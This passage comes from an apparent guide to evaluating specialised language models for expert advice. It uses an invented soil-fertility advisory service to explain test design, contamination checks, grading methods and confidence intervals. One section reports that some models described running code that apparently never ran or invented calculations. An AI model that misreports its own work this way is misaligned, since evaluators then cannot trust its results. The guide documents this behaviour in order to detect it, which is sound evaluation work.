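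The 85% pass mark also needs a justification, and the best one is a comparison with how accurately advisers answer now. The International Network suggests using human or AI baselines where they suit the purpose of the test. The service could ask several advisers to answer a sample of the questions using the state guide but no model, and grade their answers in the same way. If they get 92% right, a model that only just reaches 85% would be less accurate than they are, though the service might accept that if the model saves enough time. The pass mark may be stricter than necessary if the advisers get only 75% right.

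The service should date the criteria and circulate them before the main test, because anyone who has already seen the model score 62% may be tempted to set the pass mark at 60%. If the results fall short, FDA lists several responses that don't change the criteria. The company can bring in other evidence so that the decision depends less on the model, test more rigorously or add training data, introduce controls, change the modelling approach, or reject or revise the proposed use. The service could give the soil model the state guide to consult, or limit it to explaining terms in laboratory reports. A narrower use needs its own criteria and test, because the questions and the consequences of errors are different.

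### Drawing the questions

Real queries are the best source of questions. The service can draw them at random from a full year of emails and call notes, since farmers ask different things in different seasons. It should remove names and addresses but keep the original wording and units, without filling in missing details. Experts who make up questions tend to include details that real queries leave out, such as the laboratory method missing from "The soil test shows 20 ppm phosphorus". Past queries can also be biased, because advisers may ask a model different questions than they ask a colleague. A short pilot in which advisers put questions to the model but do not act on the replies would show how much the questions differ.

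Before drawing test questions, the service sorts the log by topic and by how serious a wrong answer would be. It then draws a fixed number from each group, a method called stratified sampling. A purely random draw might include only two or three questions about a rare subject where mistakes are serious, such as nitrate in a farm's well.

Drawing extra questions from the high-stakes groups changes what the overall score means. Suppose that high-stakes questions make up 20% of the log but half of the test, and that the model makes severe errors on 2% of them and on none of the others. Its severe-error rate would be 0.5 × 2% = 1% on the test but 0.2 × 2% = 0.4% in daily use. The service can correct for this by weighting each group's result by its share of the log. The invented service uses a simpler design, in which the main set has the same proportions as the log and the four criteria apply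 only to that set. A supplement of high-stakes questions is scored separately, and the experts read every severe error in it before the service decides.

A test for advice also needs questions with no single settled answer and questions whose answer has changed. All these examples come from Iowa's phosphorus guidance for corn.

| Kind of question | Example | What an acceptable reply contains |
|---|---|---|
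| Answerable | Bray P1 reading of 20 ppm, expected harvest of 210 bushels per acre: how much phosphate? | 67 pounds per acre |
| Unanswerable as asked | The reading is 20 ppm: how much phosphate? | A request for the laboratory method, or the rate for each method |
| Contested | Should a tenant with an insecure lease apply the full rate at "optimum"? | The chance of a yield gain (about one in four), and the reasons for applying less |
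| Recently overturned | Is a Bray P1 reading of 17 ppm "optimum"? | No, it has been "low" since 2023 |

The log will already contain unanswerable questions. Questions whose answers are contested or have been overturned are rarer, so the service may have to add some and report them separately. The revision notes of official guides are a good source, because every reading that moved from one category to another gives a question whose old answer is still in print. The service can also add questions designed to trigger a particular mistake, which have their own rules.

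### Writing the reference answers

Two experts each write a reference answer to every question, without consulting each other or seeing any model's reply. Each answer states the value with its unit, the acceptable range, the conditions under which the value holds, and the source with its date. It also lists anything that would make a reply dangerous. The experts then compare their answers.

When two experts answer a question differently, what happens to the question depends on why they differ. If one read "phosphorus" as the element and the other as phosphate, the wording is at fault, and they reword the question or remove it. If both agree that the adviser left out something essential, they keep the question in the test as an unanswerable one. If they understood the question in the same way and still disagree, it may be contested, and a third expert can help decide whether it is. Removing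 every question that caused difficulty would make the test much less like the advisers' work, which includes incomplete and contested questions.

Removing questions can also change the mix of topics, as happened when Chandak and colleagues discarded more than half of their multiple-choice questions. The advisory service can avoid this by replacing each discarded question with another from the same group.

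Agreement between two experts shows that the question is clear and the answer is standard in their field, but both experts could still be wrong, especially if they learned the answer from the same guide. An expert from another institution, or one who works from the original field trials, gives a better second opinion than a close colleague of the first expert.

#### Using models to build a test

Ran and colleagues used less expert time to build AtmosCoder-Bench, a set of 436 calculation problems in atmospheric science. They automatically extracted candidate problems from 13 textbooks and kept those that made sense on their own and had a numerical answer. If the textbook gave an answer, they used it. Otherwise, they had three leading models solve the problem independently and used the answer on which all three agreed. People then checked the answers by hand. Finally, the team removed ambiguous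 or physically impossible problems and deleted anything that gave away the calculation, such as a ready-made solving function.

Filtering problems by whether leading models agree on the answer may remove those they disagree about, which are likely to be the difficult ones. This may partly explain why GPT-5.5 with reasoning, the strongest model setup that Ran and colleagues tested, scored 97.6%. Models can also agree on a wrong answer, and only the manual check would then catch it. An advisory service that wants to find the mistakes models share should not let models set the reference answers.

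The team applied the same procedure to hydrology, environmental chemistry, ecology and soil mechanics, which gave another 131 problems. Five models ranked in the same order on these as on the atmospheric problems. Ran and colleagues conclude that the test separates models because of its design, whatever the subject. This is useful evidence that the procedure carries over to other fields, but it is little help in judging whether the scores are right, because models that differ widely in ability will rank in the same order on many tests, including poor ones.

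#### Auditing the answers

Published tests may contain more mistakes than their users expect. Ran and colleagues found defects in 19 of the 67 templates (28%) in AtmosSci-Bench. Each template produced ten problems with different numbers, so the flaws could affect about 190 of the 670 problems. A service that makes several versions of its own questions can have the same problem, because any mistake in the original is repeated in every version.

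Even a few wrong reference answers can decide whether a model passes. Suppose the soil model is right 90% of the time and 4% of the reference answers are wrong. If the model never matches a wrong reference answer, it will score 0.96 × 90% = 86.4%, and on a test of a few hundred questions the lower end of the interval will be below 85%. The limit on severe errors is even more sensitive, because a single wrong fertiliser rate in the reference answers can make a correct reply look like a severe error, or hide a real one.

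One way to find mistakes in the reference answers is to look for questions on which many models agree with each other but disagree with the reference. Nananukul and Kejriwal took the medical questions that all twelve of their main models had missed and inspected those on which at least eight models gave the same "wrong" answer. Such agreement can mean that the reference answer is wrong, or that the models have all learned the same error. An expert has to decide between the two, preferably without knowing which answer came from the models.

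If the experts check only the questions that models failed, their corrections can only raise the models' scores, because they will miss any wrong reference answer that a model matched. They should therefore also check a random sample of the remaining questions, and finish their corrections before the final test. If they find a mistake afterwards, they should correct it for every model in the comparison and report the change.

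### Checking whether the model has already seen the questions

A model trained on the test questions can repeat their answers without being able to answer similar ones. A specialised model is trained at least twice, first as a base model and then on its field, and the test questions could be in the data at any stage. Its developers can usually list the documents they used for the further training, but often not those used for the base model, which another company trained.

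Advisers want a model that knows the literature, including the state guide. But if the model has learned a particular test question together with its answer, its success on that question doesn't show whether it can answer the next one an adviser asks. Evaluators can check for this in several ways, though none is conclusive.

#### Withheld and recent documents

Developers can leave some documents out of the specialised training and write the test questions from those, as de Haan and colleagues did with review articles in astronomy. The base model may still have been trained on them, and other papers in the training data may contain the same facts in nearly the same words.

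Questions from papers newer than the model give stronger protection because the model cannot have memorised text written after its training ended. The evaluator needs the latest date from every stage of training, including fine-tuning and the training of any second model that the developers merged in. Findings also tend to circulate as preprints, talks or theses before they appear in a journal, so the model may have seen a finding before the paper was published. Questions about new findings may also test whether the model can work out something unfamiliar or admit that it does not know, rather than whether it can answer the routine questions that make up most of an adviser's work.

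This protection also expires. The MedBullets questions that Nananukul and Kejriwal used come from a collection that began to appear publicly in April 2022. The oldest model they tested came out in July 2024, so any of the models could have been trained on at least the earlier questions.

#### Changed numbers

A memorised answer becomes useless when the numbers in the question change. For example, a harvest of 180 bushels per acre removes 58 pounds of phosphate, but one of 150 bushels removes 48, so a model that has only learned "58" will get a question about the smaller harvest wrong.

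Ran and colleagues made five such variants of each of 346 problems in AtmosCoder-Bench, 1,730 in all, and recalculated the answers. The other 90 problems had no numbers that the team could usefully change. They also reworded every problem five times without changing its numbers. Accuracy stayed almost the same throughout, and no model showed a significant difference after the team corrected for the number of comparisons. The ranking of the models also hardly changed, with rank correlations of 0.90 to 0.98, where 1 means an identical order.

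This result makes it unlikely that the models were reciting the textbooks' final answers. Ran and colleagues treat it only as a limit on how much familiarity could have helped. A model may still have memorised the method from a worked example and applied it to the new numbers. For an adviser this may not matter, if the method is right and the question is standard.

Changing the numbers in a question can test whether the model uses the right soil-test category, as well as its arithmetic. Lowering a Bray P1 reading from 20 to 15 ppm moves it from "optimum" to "low" and raises the recommended phosphate from 67 to 85 pounds. A model that has learned to multiply the harvest by 0.32 will miss this increase, so the service should include variants on both sides of each category boundary.

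#### Reconstructing the question from its options

Nananukul and Kejriwal looked more directly for signs that models had memorised test questions. They showed each model only the answer options of a medical question and asked it to write the question. Another model, Claude Sonnet 5, judged whether the written question matched the original. The strongest models succeeded on about one question in four.

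For each model, the team then separated the questions the model could reconstruct from those it could not. If a high score came mainly from memorised questions, accuracy should drop on the ones the model could not reconstruct. Accuracy did not drop, which suggests that the models' multiple-choice scores do not depend mainly on memorisation.

A successful reconstruction is weak evidence that the model has seen the question. Given the options "Bray P1", "Olsen", "Mehlich-3" and "Morgan", anyone familiar with soil testing would guess that the question is about choosing a phosphorus test. Nananukul and Kejriwal acknowledge that a model may also recognise a question it cannot reproduce, so a failed reconstruction is little evidence that the question is new to it. The share of memorised questions could therefore be higher or lower than a quarter.

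A control group would make the method more informative. The advisory service could write some new multiple-choice questions, keep them unpublished, and ask the model to reconstruct them too. Because the model can't have seen these questions, any success must come from inference. If it reconstructs 20% of the new questions and 25% of the published ones, memory explains little of the result. If it reconstructs only 5% of the new ones and still 25% of the published ones, the published questions have probably leaked. The two groups need to be similar in topic and style, and the check works only for multiple-choice questions.

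### Keeping a final set

Leakage also happens during the evaluation. The service will want to improve the soil model's 62% before the main test, perhaps by changing its instructions or giving it the state guide. Each time someone keeps a change because it raised the score, the system fits those particular questions a little better, and the score predicts performance on other questions less reliably. The service therefore needs a practice set for making these changes and a final set that the developers never see.

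The FDA also asks companies to keep the data they use to develop a model separate from the data they use to test it, and to justify any overlap. NIST has a programme that evaluates models on blind test data, beginning with models that process images as well as text. The programme is meant to keep models from being exposed to the test data in advance, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

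The service should group questions that are nearly the same, including versions with different numbers, and then assign each group at random to either the development set or the final test. A year of queries may contain one question about lime in ten different wordings. If five of them go into each set, the developers will in effect have practised on part of the final test.

Someone outside the development team should hold the final set of questions and run the test. If the model's weights have been downloaded, the test can run on the service's own computers, and the questions stay there. The comparison with a hosted general-purpose model is harder to keep private, because the provider receives every question. The service can look for a contract that bars the provider from storing the questions or training on them, and run this comparison last. It also has to decide whether the models may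 search the web during the test. Smith reports that NIST considers this choice particularly important, since a model with internet access may find the answers online. If advisers will use the model with web search, the test should allow it too, and the reference answers must then stay offline.

If the soil model fails the final set and its developers learn which questions it got wrong, a second attempt on the same questions will partly measure how well they fixed those particular answers. The service should therefore have its experts prepare a reserve set at the start, drawn from the same groups, and keep it unopened until a revised model is ready.

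## Grading open-ended answers

A program can grade a multiple-choice test from a list of correct letters. Open-ended answers are harder to grade, because a reply can give the right fertiliser rate in unexpected words or include wrong advice alongside it. Experts can read every reply, but their time is expensive, so most evaluators use software or another language model for at least some of the grading. The invented advisory service needs several methods, since its questions call for anything from single numbers to page-long explanations.

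### Comparing the wording

The oldest automatic methods measure how closely a reply resembles the reference answer. BLEU counts how many of the reply's sequences of one to four words also occur in the reference, and lowers the score of very short replies. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order, even if other words come between them.

Suppose the reference answer is "Apply 67 pounds of phosphate per acre". The wrong reply "Apply 85 pounds of phosphate per acre" shares six of seven words with the reference, so it scores 86% on ROUGE-L. The correct reply "Roughly 67 lb P₂O₅ an acre" shares only "67" and "acre", so it scores 31%.

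Embedding methods are meant to compare meaning rather than wording. An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model computes from a text, and texts with similar meanings tend to have similar embeddings. BERTScore compares the embeddings of individual tokens, while sentence similarity compares one embedding for each whole text. Both can give a high score to a correct paraphrase of the reference answer, but also to a reply that matches the reference except for one wrong number.

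Lama and colleagues compared four such measures with GPT-5's marks on their 204 astronomy problems. The correlations were 0.68 for ROUGE-L, 0.66 for sentence similarity, −0.11 for BERTScore and −0.60 for BLEU, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relation. Models with higher BLEU scores therefore tended to answer fewer problems correctly.

These correlations evidently compare the average scores of 14 models, because calculating the ROUGE-L correlation from the published averages gives almost the same figure (0.67). Even the strongest correlation shows only that a measure can roughly rank models, not that it can distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

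All four measures also scored the specialised model, AstroSage-70B, slightly higher than GPT-OSS 120B, although GPT-5 gave AstroSage-70B's answers only about half as many marks. Lama and colleagues explain that a wrong solution can resemble the reference because it uses the field's vocabulary, while a correct one may differ from it because it follows another derivation. Developers train specialised models on text full of this vocabulary, so the problem is likely to recur in other fields.

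In *Beyond BLEU* (Nainia, Vignes-Lebbe and colleagues, 2025), a biodiversity expert rated the accuracy of 100 answers from a model trained on French botanical texts. The correlation between these ratings and each answer's score was 0.22 for BLEU, 0.29 for ROUGE-L and 0.32 for BERTScore. In one case, the reference answer said that a leaf's hairs were white. The model also correctly described them as dense and semi-erect, and got a BLEU score of 1.7 out of 100. The expert's average rating was 4.74 out of 5, and any measure would correlate weakly with so few poor answers in the sample. Still, none of these measures is good enough to decide whether advice is right. The service could use them to find replies that changed between two versions of the soil model, and then have someone read those replies.

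### Matching answers to a reference

In answer matching, the grading model receives the question, the reply and a reference answer, and only has to check whether the reply matches the reference. If the reference is "67 pounds of phosphate", it should accept "67 lb P₂O₅" and reject "67 pounds of phosphorus". Without a reference answer, the grading model has to work out for itself whether the reply is right. If it learned Iowa's 2013 phosphorus classes, it may pass a reply that repeats them even if they have since been revised.

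Chandak and colleagues tested both kinds of grading with a statistic called Scott's pi, which measures how much two graders agree beyond what chance would produce. Suppose two graders each pass 90% of answers and agree on 95% of them. By chance alone they would agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82%, so

pi = (0.95 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.72.

A value of 1 means complete agreement. Raw agreement looks much better than this when most answers are right.

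On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, having the reference answers mattered far more for grading than the size of the model. A rule-based program could establish which answers were correct, and a small matching model with 1.7 billion weights agreed closely with that program, with a pi of 0.97. DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights, reached only 0.72 as a judge without the reference answers, but 0.98 with them.

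No program can check the answers to MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, so two of the researchers graded four models' replies by hand, using web search and calculators. The results cover the 493 MMLU-Pro and 126 GPQA-Diamond questions that passed their check for a single clear answer. On both sets, recent matching models agreed with a human grader about as well as the two humans agreed with each other. Judges without a reference agreed less well. More than 80% of the mistakes made by the strongest of these judges were wrong answers marked as correct, the more dangerous kind of mistake for someone testing advice.

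The human graders and the matching models used the same reference answers. The results therefore show that a model can take over comparing a reply with a reference, but a wrong reference would cause errors in both human and model grading.

The results also apply only to questions with one right answer, and the question that omits the laboratory method has at least two good replies. Chandak and colleagues did not test whether the matching model would wrongly accept a vague reply or one that lists several answers. If a question specifies the Bray P1 method, "0, 67 or 85 pounds, depending on the method" contains the right number but leaves the adviser to choose. The service should instruct the matching model to reject such replies, and give it the unit and the acceptable range.

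Answer matching is the best choice when experts can write down the one right answer. It also cost no more than multiple choice for the 17 models that Chandak and colleagues compared, because the models wrote longer replies when they were given options. Judging without a reference makes sense mainly when a grader can check a solution more easily than experts can list all the good ones, as with a soil-sampling schedule that has to cover every field twice in four years.

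### Scoring with a rubric

A rubric is a list of criteria, each with points attached, that experts write for a particular question. It suits answers that can be good in several ways, or only partly good. The invented service might use this rubric for the question that omits the laboratory method.

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Asks which method the laboratory used, or gives the rate for each | +5 |
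| States any rate in pounds of phosphate per acre | +2 |
| Says that the rates are for corn on Iowa soils sampled to six inches | +2 |
| Says how likely extra yield is | +1 |
| Gives one rate as if the method did not matter | −4 |

A grader decides whether the reply meets each criterion, adds up the points and divides by the 10 available. A reply that only asks for the method gets 5 out of 10. A reply that firmly recommends 67 pounds and meets the three criteria about units, conditions and yield gets 2 + 2 + 1 − 4 = 1 out of 10. Without the negative criterion, the second reply would also get 5, even though its recommendation could be a severe error.

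The best-known example is HealthBench, a medical benchmark that OpenAI released in 2025. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations, with a median of 11 criteria each. GPT-4.1 grades the responses. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) applies HealthBench's method to Google's AI-written search summaries, sending GPT-4.1 each criterion in a separate request. About 30% of the criteria described content that a summary should avoid.

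OpenAI checked the grader against doctors' decisions on whether replies met the criteria. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that GPT-4.1 agreed with doctors about as well as doctors agreed with each other. *Does the Citation Matter?* describes a way to test any grader against the file of doctors' decisions, which has 60,896 entries. The measure, macro-F1, gives equal weight to how well the grader identifies met and unmet criteria. If replies meet 90% of the criteria, a grader that always decides "met" is right 90% of the time but has a macro-F1 of only 0.47.

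*GAPS* (2025) criticises how experts choose the points, arguing that HealthBench gives no clear reason for ranking one criterion above another. It generates its own criteria automatically from clinical guidelines. However, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, cites a benchmark in which replacing model-written criteria with expert ones raised the judge's accuracy by about 27%. The advisory service can meet both concerns by having its experts write the criteria and note which passage of the state guide supports each one. The wording also has to be specific. *ExecRubrics* (2026) warns that graders interpret vague criteria differently or fall back on a general impression. For instance, "Mentions the method" is vague because a reply could meet it by mentioning Bray P1 without asking whether the laboratory used it.

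A total score can hide a serious weakness. *InclusionMed* (InclusionMed Collaboration, 2026) tested current models on HealthBench Professional, a 2026 successor to HealthBench that uses clinicians' real chats. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 59.5 out of 100 on medical understanding but 21.0 on safety and ethics. Seven of the ten leading models scored lowest on gathering information and clarifying the question, the skill that the missing laboratory method tests. The paper also found that scores on the original HealthBench are now a poor way to tell which model is better.

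To apply its pass criteria, the service must use each reply's points to decide whether the reply is acceptable. *ClinConsensus* has 30 criteria for each case and gives no credit to a reply that meets too few of them. The service could set a similar minimum score, but it should also name criteria that every acceptable reply must meet, such as dealing with the missing method. It should record severe errors separately, so that points for style or completeness cannot offset them.

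### Running the calculation

An evaluator can grade numerical questions by running a program that the model writes and comparing the result with a known value, as Ran and colleagues did for AtmosCoder-Bench. Each model had to write a Python function, and the team marked each part of a multi-part question separately. The same program always gets the same mark, which is not guaranteed when a language model does the grading.

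Running the code also ensures that the calculation takes place. In an earlier benchmark, Ran and colleagues found solutions that described running code when apparently no code had run. In their own tests, only smaller models invented calculations, and only rarely. Unfinished calculations were more common. In one kind of problem, the size of a particle depends on a correction that depends on the size, so the model has to repeat the calculation until the result settles. Models that answered in prose often stopped after one round, or stated that more rounds were necessary without doing them.

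The method penalises models that are weak at programming. Two climate models built on older base models scored between 0.8% and 3.1% in code and did better in prose. The method also ignores everything in a reply except the number.

Since the advisers will read prose, the service should test the soil model's prose and use code only for grading. A program, or a model that only extracts values, can take the number and unit from the reply. Code can then convert the unit and compare the result with the reference, so that "29 pounds of phosphorus" is accepted when the reference is 67 pounds of phosphate. A 5% tolerance accepts answers from about 64 to 70 pounds when the reference is 67, but allows no difference when the reference is zero, so those questions need a fixed margin in pounds.

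### Checking the claims in a long answer

A page of advice may contain twenty statements, some right and some wrong, and experts cannot write a single reference answer for all of them. One alternative is to check the statements separately. Abu Ahmad, Rauscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?*, did this for 200-word paragraphs that models wrote about 2,500 scientific concepts. Their benchmark is called SciFactCheck. The grading goes through these steps:

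1. A language model splits the reply into claims that can each be true or false. "At 20 ppm by Bray P1, phosphorus is optimum for corn, so apply 67 pounds of phosphate per acre" contains one claim about the category and another about the rate.
2. A search program looks for passages about each claim in a chosen source.
3. A language model reads the passages and decides whether they support the claim.
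4. The tool calculates a score from the share of supported claims. It also lowers the score of replies with few claims, because a model could otherwise score 100% by writing one safe sentence.
5. A separate program checks whether the works that the model cites exist.

For steps 2 to 4, the team used VeriScore, which searched the web for pages from the past year, and OpenFActScore, which searched the full text of a review paper on the subject. The two tools' scores were only weakly correlated (0.22), so the choice of source greatly affects the result. For example, Iowa's 2013 guide would support a soil model's claim that 17 ppm by Bray P1 is "optimum", but the 2023 guide would not. The service should therefore restrict the search to current official guides and the research behind them.

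#### How far people agree with the tools

To validate VeriScore and OpenFActScore, Abu Ahmad and colleagues had each of 958 claims from two models judged by two annotators with at least a bachelor's degree in the relevant field. The annotators agreed on 72% of the claims, but their Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.30. VeriScore's kappa with the annotators was 0.27, and OpenFActScore's was 0.05.

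VeriScore may have an unfair advantage because the annotators relied mainly on the web passages it had found. Its result is also hard to interpret because the annotators agreed so little with each other that a disagreement between them and the tool could be either's error. Researchers with more specialised training might have agreed more often. Agreement also varied by field, with a kappa of 0.57 in the life sciences and 0.06 in the arts and humanities.

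Before trusting such a tool, the advisory service should have two of its own experts judge the same sample of claims. If the experts often disagree, the service needs clearer instructions or narrower claims before it can learn much from comparing the tool with either of them.

#### Checking the citations

Citations are easier to check because a cited paper either exists or does not. Abu Ahmad and colleagues used a program that looked up each citation by identifier or title in CrossRef, a registry of scholarly publications. It accepted a citation if the title was at least 90% similar to a registered one. A person checked 115 citations by hand, and the program was right about 90% of them.

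Most of the program's correct decisions were to reject invented papers. Of the 39 citations it accepted, eight, or about one in five, did not exist, so its accuracy is less reassuring for citations that pass. The share of false citations among those accepted would be smaller for a model that invents fewer papers.

The program does not check whether a paper supports the claim beside it. In the sample, ten of the 35 papers that existed were unrelated to the subject, all ten in the arts and humanities. To check advice, an expert has to open the cited guide and look for the recommended rate.

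#### What claim checking leaves out

Checking claims separately also misses omissions. A reply to the question about 20 ppm might include a correct explanation of the Bray P1 categories but no question about whether the laboratory used that method. Every claim would pass, but the advice could still be wrong for the farm. The service can use claim checking to find doubtful statements in long explanations and a rubric to detect omissions.

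### Testing a model judge against another judge

Answer matching, rubrics and claim checking all rely on a language model's decisions, so the evaluator has to find out how often they are wrong. A quick first test is to have a second model grade the same answers. Lama and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade the astronomy answers of the five best models other than Claude itself.

| Model | Average mark from GPT-5 | Average mark from Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Answers with identical marks |
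|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.708 | 0.694 | 87% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.654 | 0.669 | 88% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.431 | 0.532 | 62% |
| AstroSage-70B | 0.333 | 0.363 | 87% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.328 | 0.488 | 61% |

The same two models lead with either judge, but AstroSage-70B nearly ties with GPT-OSS 20B under one judge and trails it by 12.5 points when Claude grades the answers. An institution choosing between AstroSage-70B and GPT-OSS 20B would need experts to decide which is better.

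Judges can also disagree on individual answers even when their average marks are similar. They gave different marks to 13% of GPT-5.5's answers, but its average changed by only 1.5 points because the increases and decreases largely cancelled out.

Model judges may favour models from their own family. GPT-5 did not consistently do so here, since it gave both GPT-OSS models lower marks than Claude did. Lama and colleagues did not have experts settle the disagreements, so nobody knows which judge was right more often. A second judge can show that a score is unstable, but only expert grading can show that it is correct, because two judges can agree by making the same mistake.

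### Correcting the score with an expert-graded sample

Experts can measure a judge's errors by grading a sample of the answers themselves. They should not see the judge's verdicts or the name of the model that wrote each answer. Two numbers describe the judge's accuracy: the share of right answers it accepts (*a*) and the share of wrong answers it accepts (*b*).

Suppose the advisory service improves the invented soil model by giving it the state guide to consult, and then tests it on 200 new questions. A model judge accepts 186 of the answers, or 93%. The experts have graded 150 answers from the last practice round and found 100 right and 50 wrong. The judge accepted 98 of the right answers and 24 of the wrong ones, so *a* = 0.98 and *b* = 0.48.

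If the true share of right answers is *t*, the judge's pass rate *p* consists of the right answers that it accepts and the wrong answers that it accepts:

*p* = *a* × *t* + *b* × (1 − *t*).

Rearranging this gives the corrected rate:

*t* = (*p* − *b*) / (*a* − *b*) = (0.93 − 0.48) / (0.98 − 0.48) = 0.90.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives an equivalent formula and traces it to Rogan and Gladen (1978). The service can now estimate how many of the 200 answers are correct.

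| | Right answers | Wrong answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 176 | 10 | 186 |
| Judge fails | 4 | 10 | 14 |
| Total | 180 | 20 | 200 |

The judge passed almost half of the wrong answers, but correcting for this lowers the average by only three points, from 93% to 90%, because most of the answers were right. The same judge would be much further off for weaker models. If a model answered 62% of questions correctly, the judge would pass 0.98 × 0.62 + 0.48 × 0.38 = 79% of its answers. The true difference between this model and the improved one is 28 points, but the judge's scores would show only 14.

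#### How uncertain the correction is

The corrected rate is uncertain because both the test and the expert-graded sample are small. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for a 95% interval that includes both sources of error. The soil model's interval runs from about 80% to almost 100%. The service requires a lower end of at least 85%, so the model would not pass on this evidence. If experts had graded all 200 answers and found 180 right, the interval would be less than half as wide.

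The interval is wide partly because the formula divides by *a* − *b*, which is only 0.50 here, so the effect of any sampling error is doubled. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when this difference is small. A better judge, such as one that has the reference answers, would therefore help.

A larger expert-graded sample would also help. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with about ten right and ten wrong answers, then using the first estimates to decide how many more of each kind to grade. With the soil model's numbers, grading about five right answers for every two wrong ones gives the most precise average. The service may still want to grade a larger share of wrong answers, because they show which mistakes the judge overlooks.

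The formula allows the proportion of right answers to differ between the sample and the test, as it does here. But it assumes that the judge misgrades right answers at the same rate in both sets, and likewise for wrong answers. This may not hold if the improved model's remaining errors are subtler than its earlier ones, because the judge would then miss more of them. The astronomy comparison suggests that a judge's error rates can also depend on the model it grades, since the two judges gave identical marks to 88% of one model's answers but only 61% of another's. The service should therefore have experts grade some answers from each model it compares, including the latest version of the soil model.

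#### Finding the errors themselves

The correction estimates how many answers are wrong, but not which ones. Any of the ten wrong answers among the 186 that the judge passed could be a severe error, and experts who reread only the 14 failed answers would miss all ten. Reading a random 50 of the passed answers would uncover two or three of them on average.

With 200 answers, the experts should read them all, which takes one expert about ten hours at three minutes each. A model judge is more useful in the practice rounds, where the service may grade thousands of answers, mainly to find out whether a change helped. When the final test is too large for the experts to grade in full, they should read every answer the judge failed, every answer to a high-stakes question and a random sample of the rest.

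## Uncertainty in scores from small test sets

Expert-written tests are small because each question takes a lot of expert work. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) gives the example of CUAD, 510 contracts that law students labelled and experienced lawyers reviewed, at an estimated cost of about $2 million. More than 60 mathematicians helped to create FrontierMath, which has only around 300 problems in 23 categories, some with fewer than three problems. In the invented advisory service, if both experts write a reference answer to every question and each answer takes half an hour, 200 questions take 200 hours of work before anyone grades a reply.

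On a small test, which questions happen to be chosen can move the score by several points, enough to decide whether the model passes.

### What a 95% interval means

Suppose the improved soil model, which can consult the state guide, gives acceptable answers to 44 of 50 pilot questions, or 88%. Another 50 questions from the same log might have produced 42 or 47 acceptable answers. The service wants to know the true rate, which is the share of acceptable answers across all questions of this kind that advisers could ask. To estimate such a rate, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population.

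A method's 95% intervals should contain the true rate in 95% of repeated tests. The share that actually contain it is the method's interval coverage. If coverage is only 85%, the intervals are too narrow, and the evaluator will be too sure of the result. The 95% describes the method over many tests, so nobody can tell whether a particular interval contains the true rate.

The interval is narrower if the evaluator cares only about the questions in the test. NIST points out that two models may therefore differ significantly on a benchmark while their difference across the larger set of similar questions remains uncertain. The advisory service needs the wider interval because its advisers will ask new questions.

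Neither interval allows for wrong reference answers or unrepresentative questions, and adding more questions of the same kind doesn't reduce those errors.

### The usual formula

Most evaluators who report an interval use a formula that rests on the central limit theorem (CLT). According to this theorem, the average of many independent results varies from test to test in a roughly normal, bell-shaped pattern. If *p* is the share of right answers and *n* the number of questions, the 95% interval is

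*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

The square root is the standard error, a typical distance between the score and the true rate. For the pilot it is √(0.88 × 0.12 / 50) = 0.046, which gives an interval of 79% to 97%.

If the model had answered all 50 questions correctly, the standard error would be √(1 × 0 / 50) = 0 and the interval would run from 100% to 100%. But a model with a true accuracy of 98% would get all 50 right in 0.98⁵⁰ = 36% of tests, so a perfect score cannot prove that a model never makes mistakes. With 48 right answers out of 50, the interval runs from 91% to an impossible 101%.

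The formula fails because it estimates the spread from the observed score. When that score happens to be close to 100%, the formula underestimates the spread.

### Two intervals for small tests

The statistician E. B. Wilson published a better interval in 1927. It contains every true rate that would make the observed score unsurprising. For each possible rate *t*, the standard error is √(*t*(1 − *t*)/*n*), and *t* belongs in the interval if the score lies within 1.96 of these standard errors. Solving for the two limits gives

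(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96.

In the pilot, *z*²/*n* is 0.077. The interval is centred on (0.88 + 0.038) / 1.077 = 0.853 and extends 0.091 on either side, from 76% to 94%. If all 50 answers were right, the interval would run from 93% to 100%.

A Bayesian calculation gives almost the same limits. It starts with a prior, which describes how plausible each true rate was before the test. If every rate from 0% to 100% was equally plausible, the true rate then follows a Beta(1 + right, 1 + wrong) distribution after the test, which is Beta(45, 7) for the pilot. Cutting off 2.5% at each end leaves a range of 76% to 94%. For 50 right answers out of 50, the range is 93% to almost 100%.

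Statisticians call this range a credible interval. Given the prior, the true rate has a 95% probability of lying inside it. Many people wrongly read an ordinary confidence interval the same way. The Beta distribution also gives the probability that the soil model's true rate is at least 85%. After the pilot, that probability is 66%, which gives the service some reason to continue but is far from enough for a decision.

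Evaluators who use this method have to justify their choice of prior. Bowyer and colleagues use a flat prior so that the test results, not earlier beliefs, determine the interval. A prior that favours high scores because similar models did well would raise the new model's estimated score before it had answered any questions.

### How often the intervals are right

Nobody knows a real model's true accuracy, so Bowyer and colleagues measured coverage on simulated tests. They drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0% and 100%. For each one they generated 200 tests at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), 80,000 tests in all. They counted how many of each method's intervals contained the true accuracy. Repeating the experiment five times with new random numbers hardly changed the results.

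With 100 questions, the usual 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, and even less often with fewer questions. Coverage for Wilson and Beta intervals stayed close to 95% at all four test sizes. The Clopper-Pearson interval, which guarantees at least 95% coverage, was wider than it needed to be.

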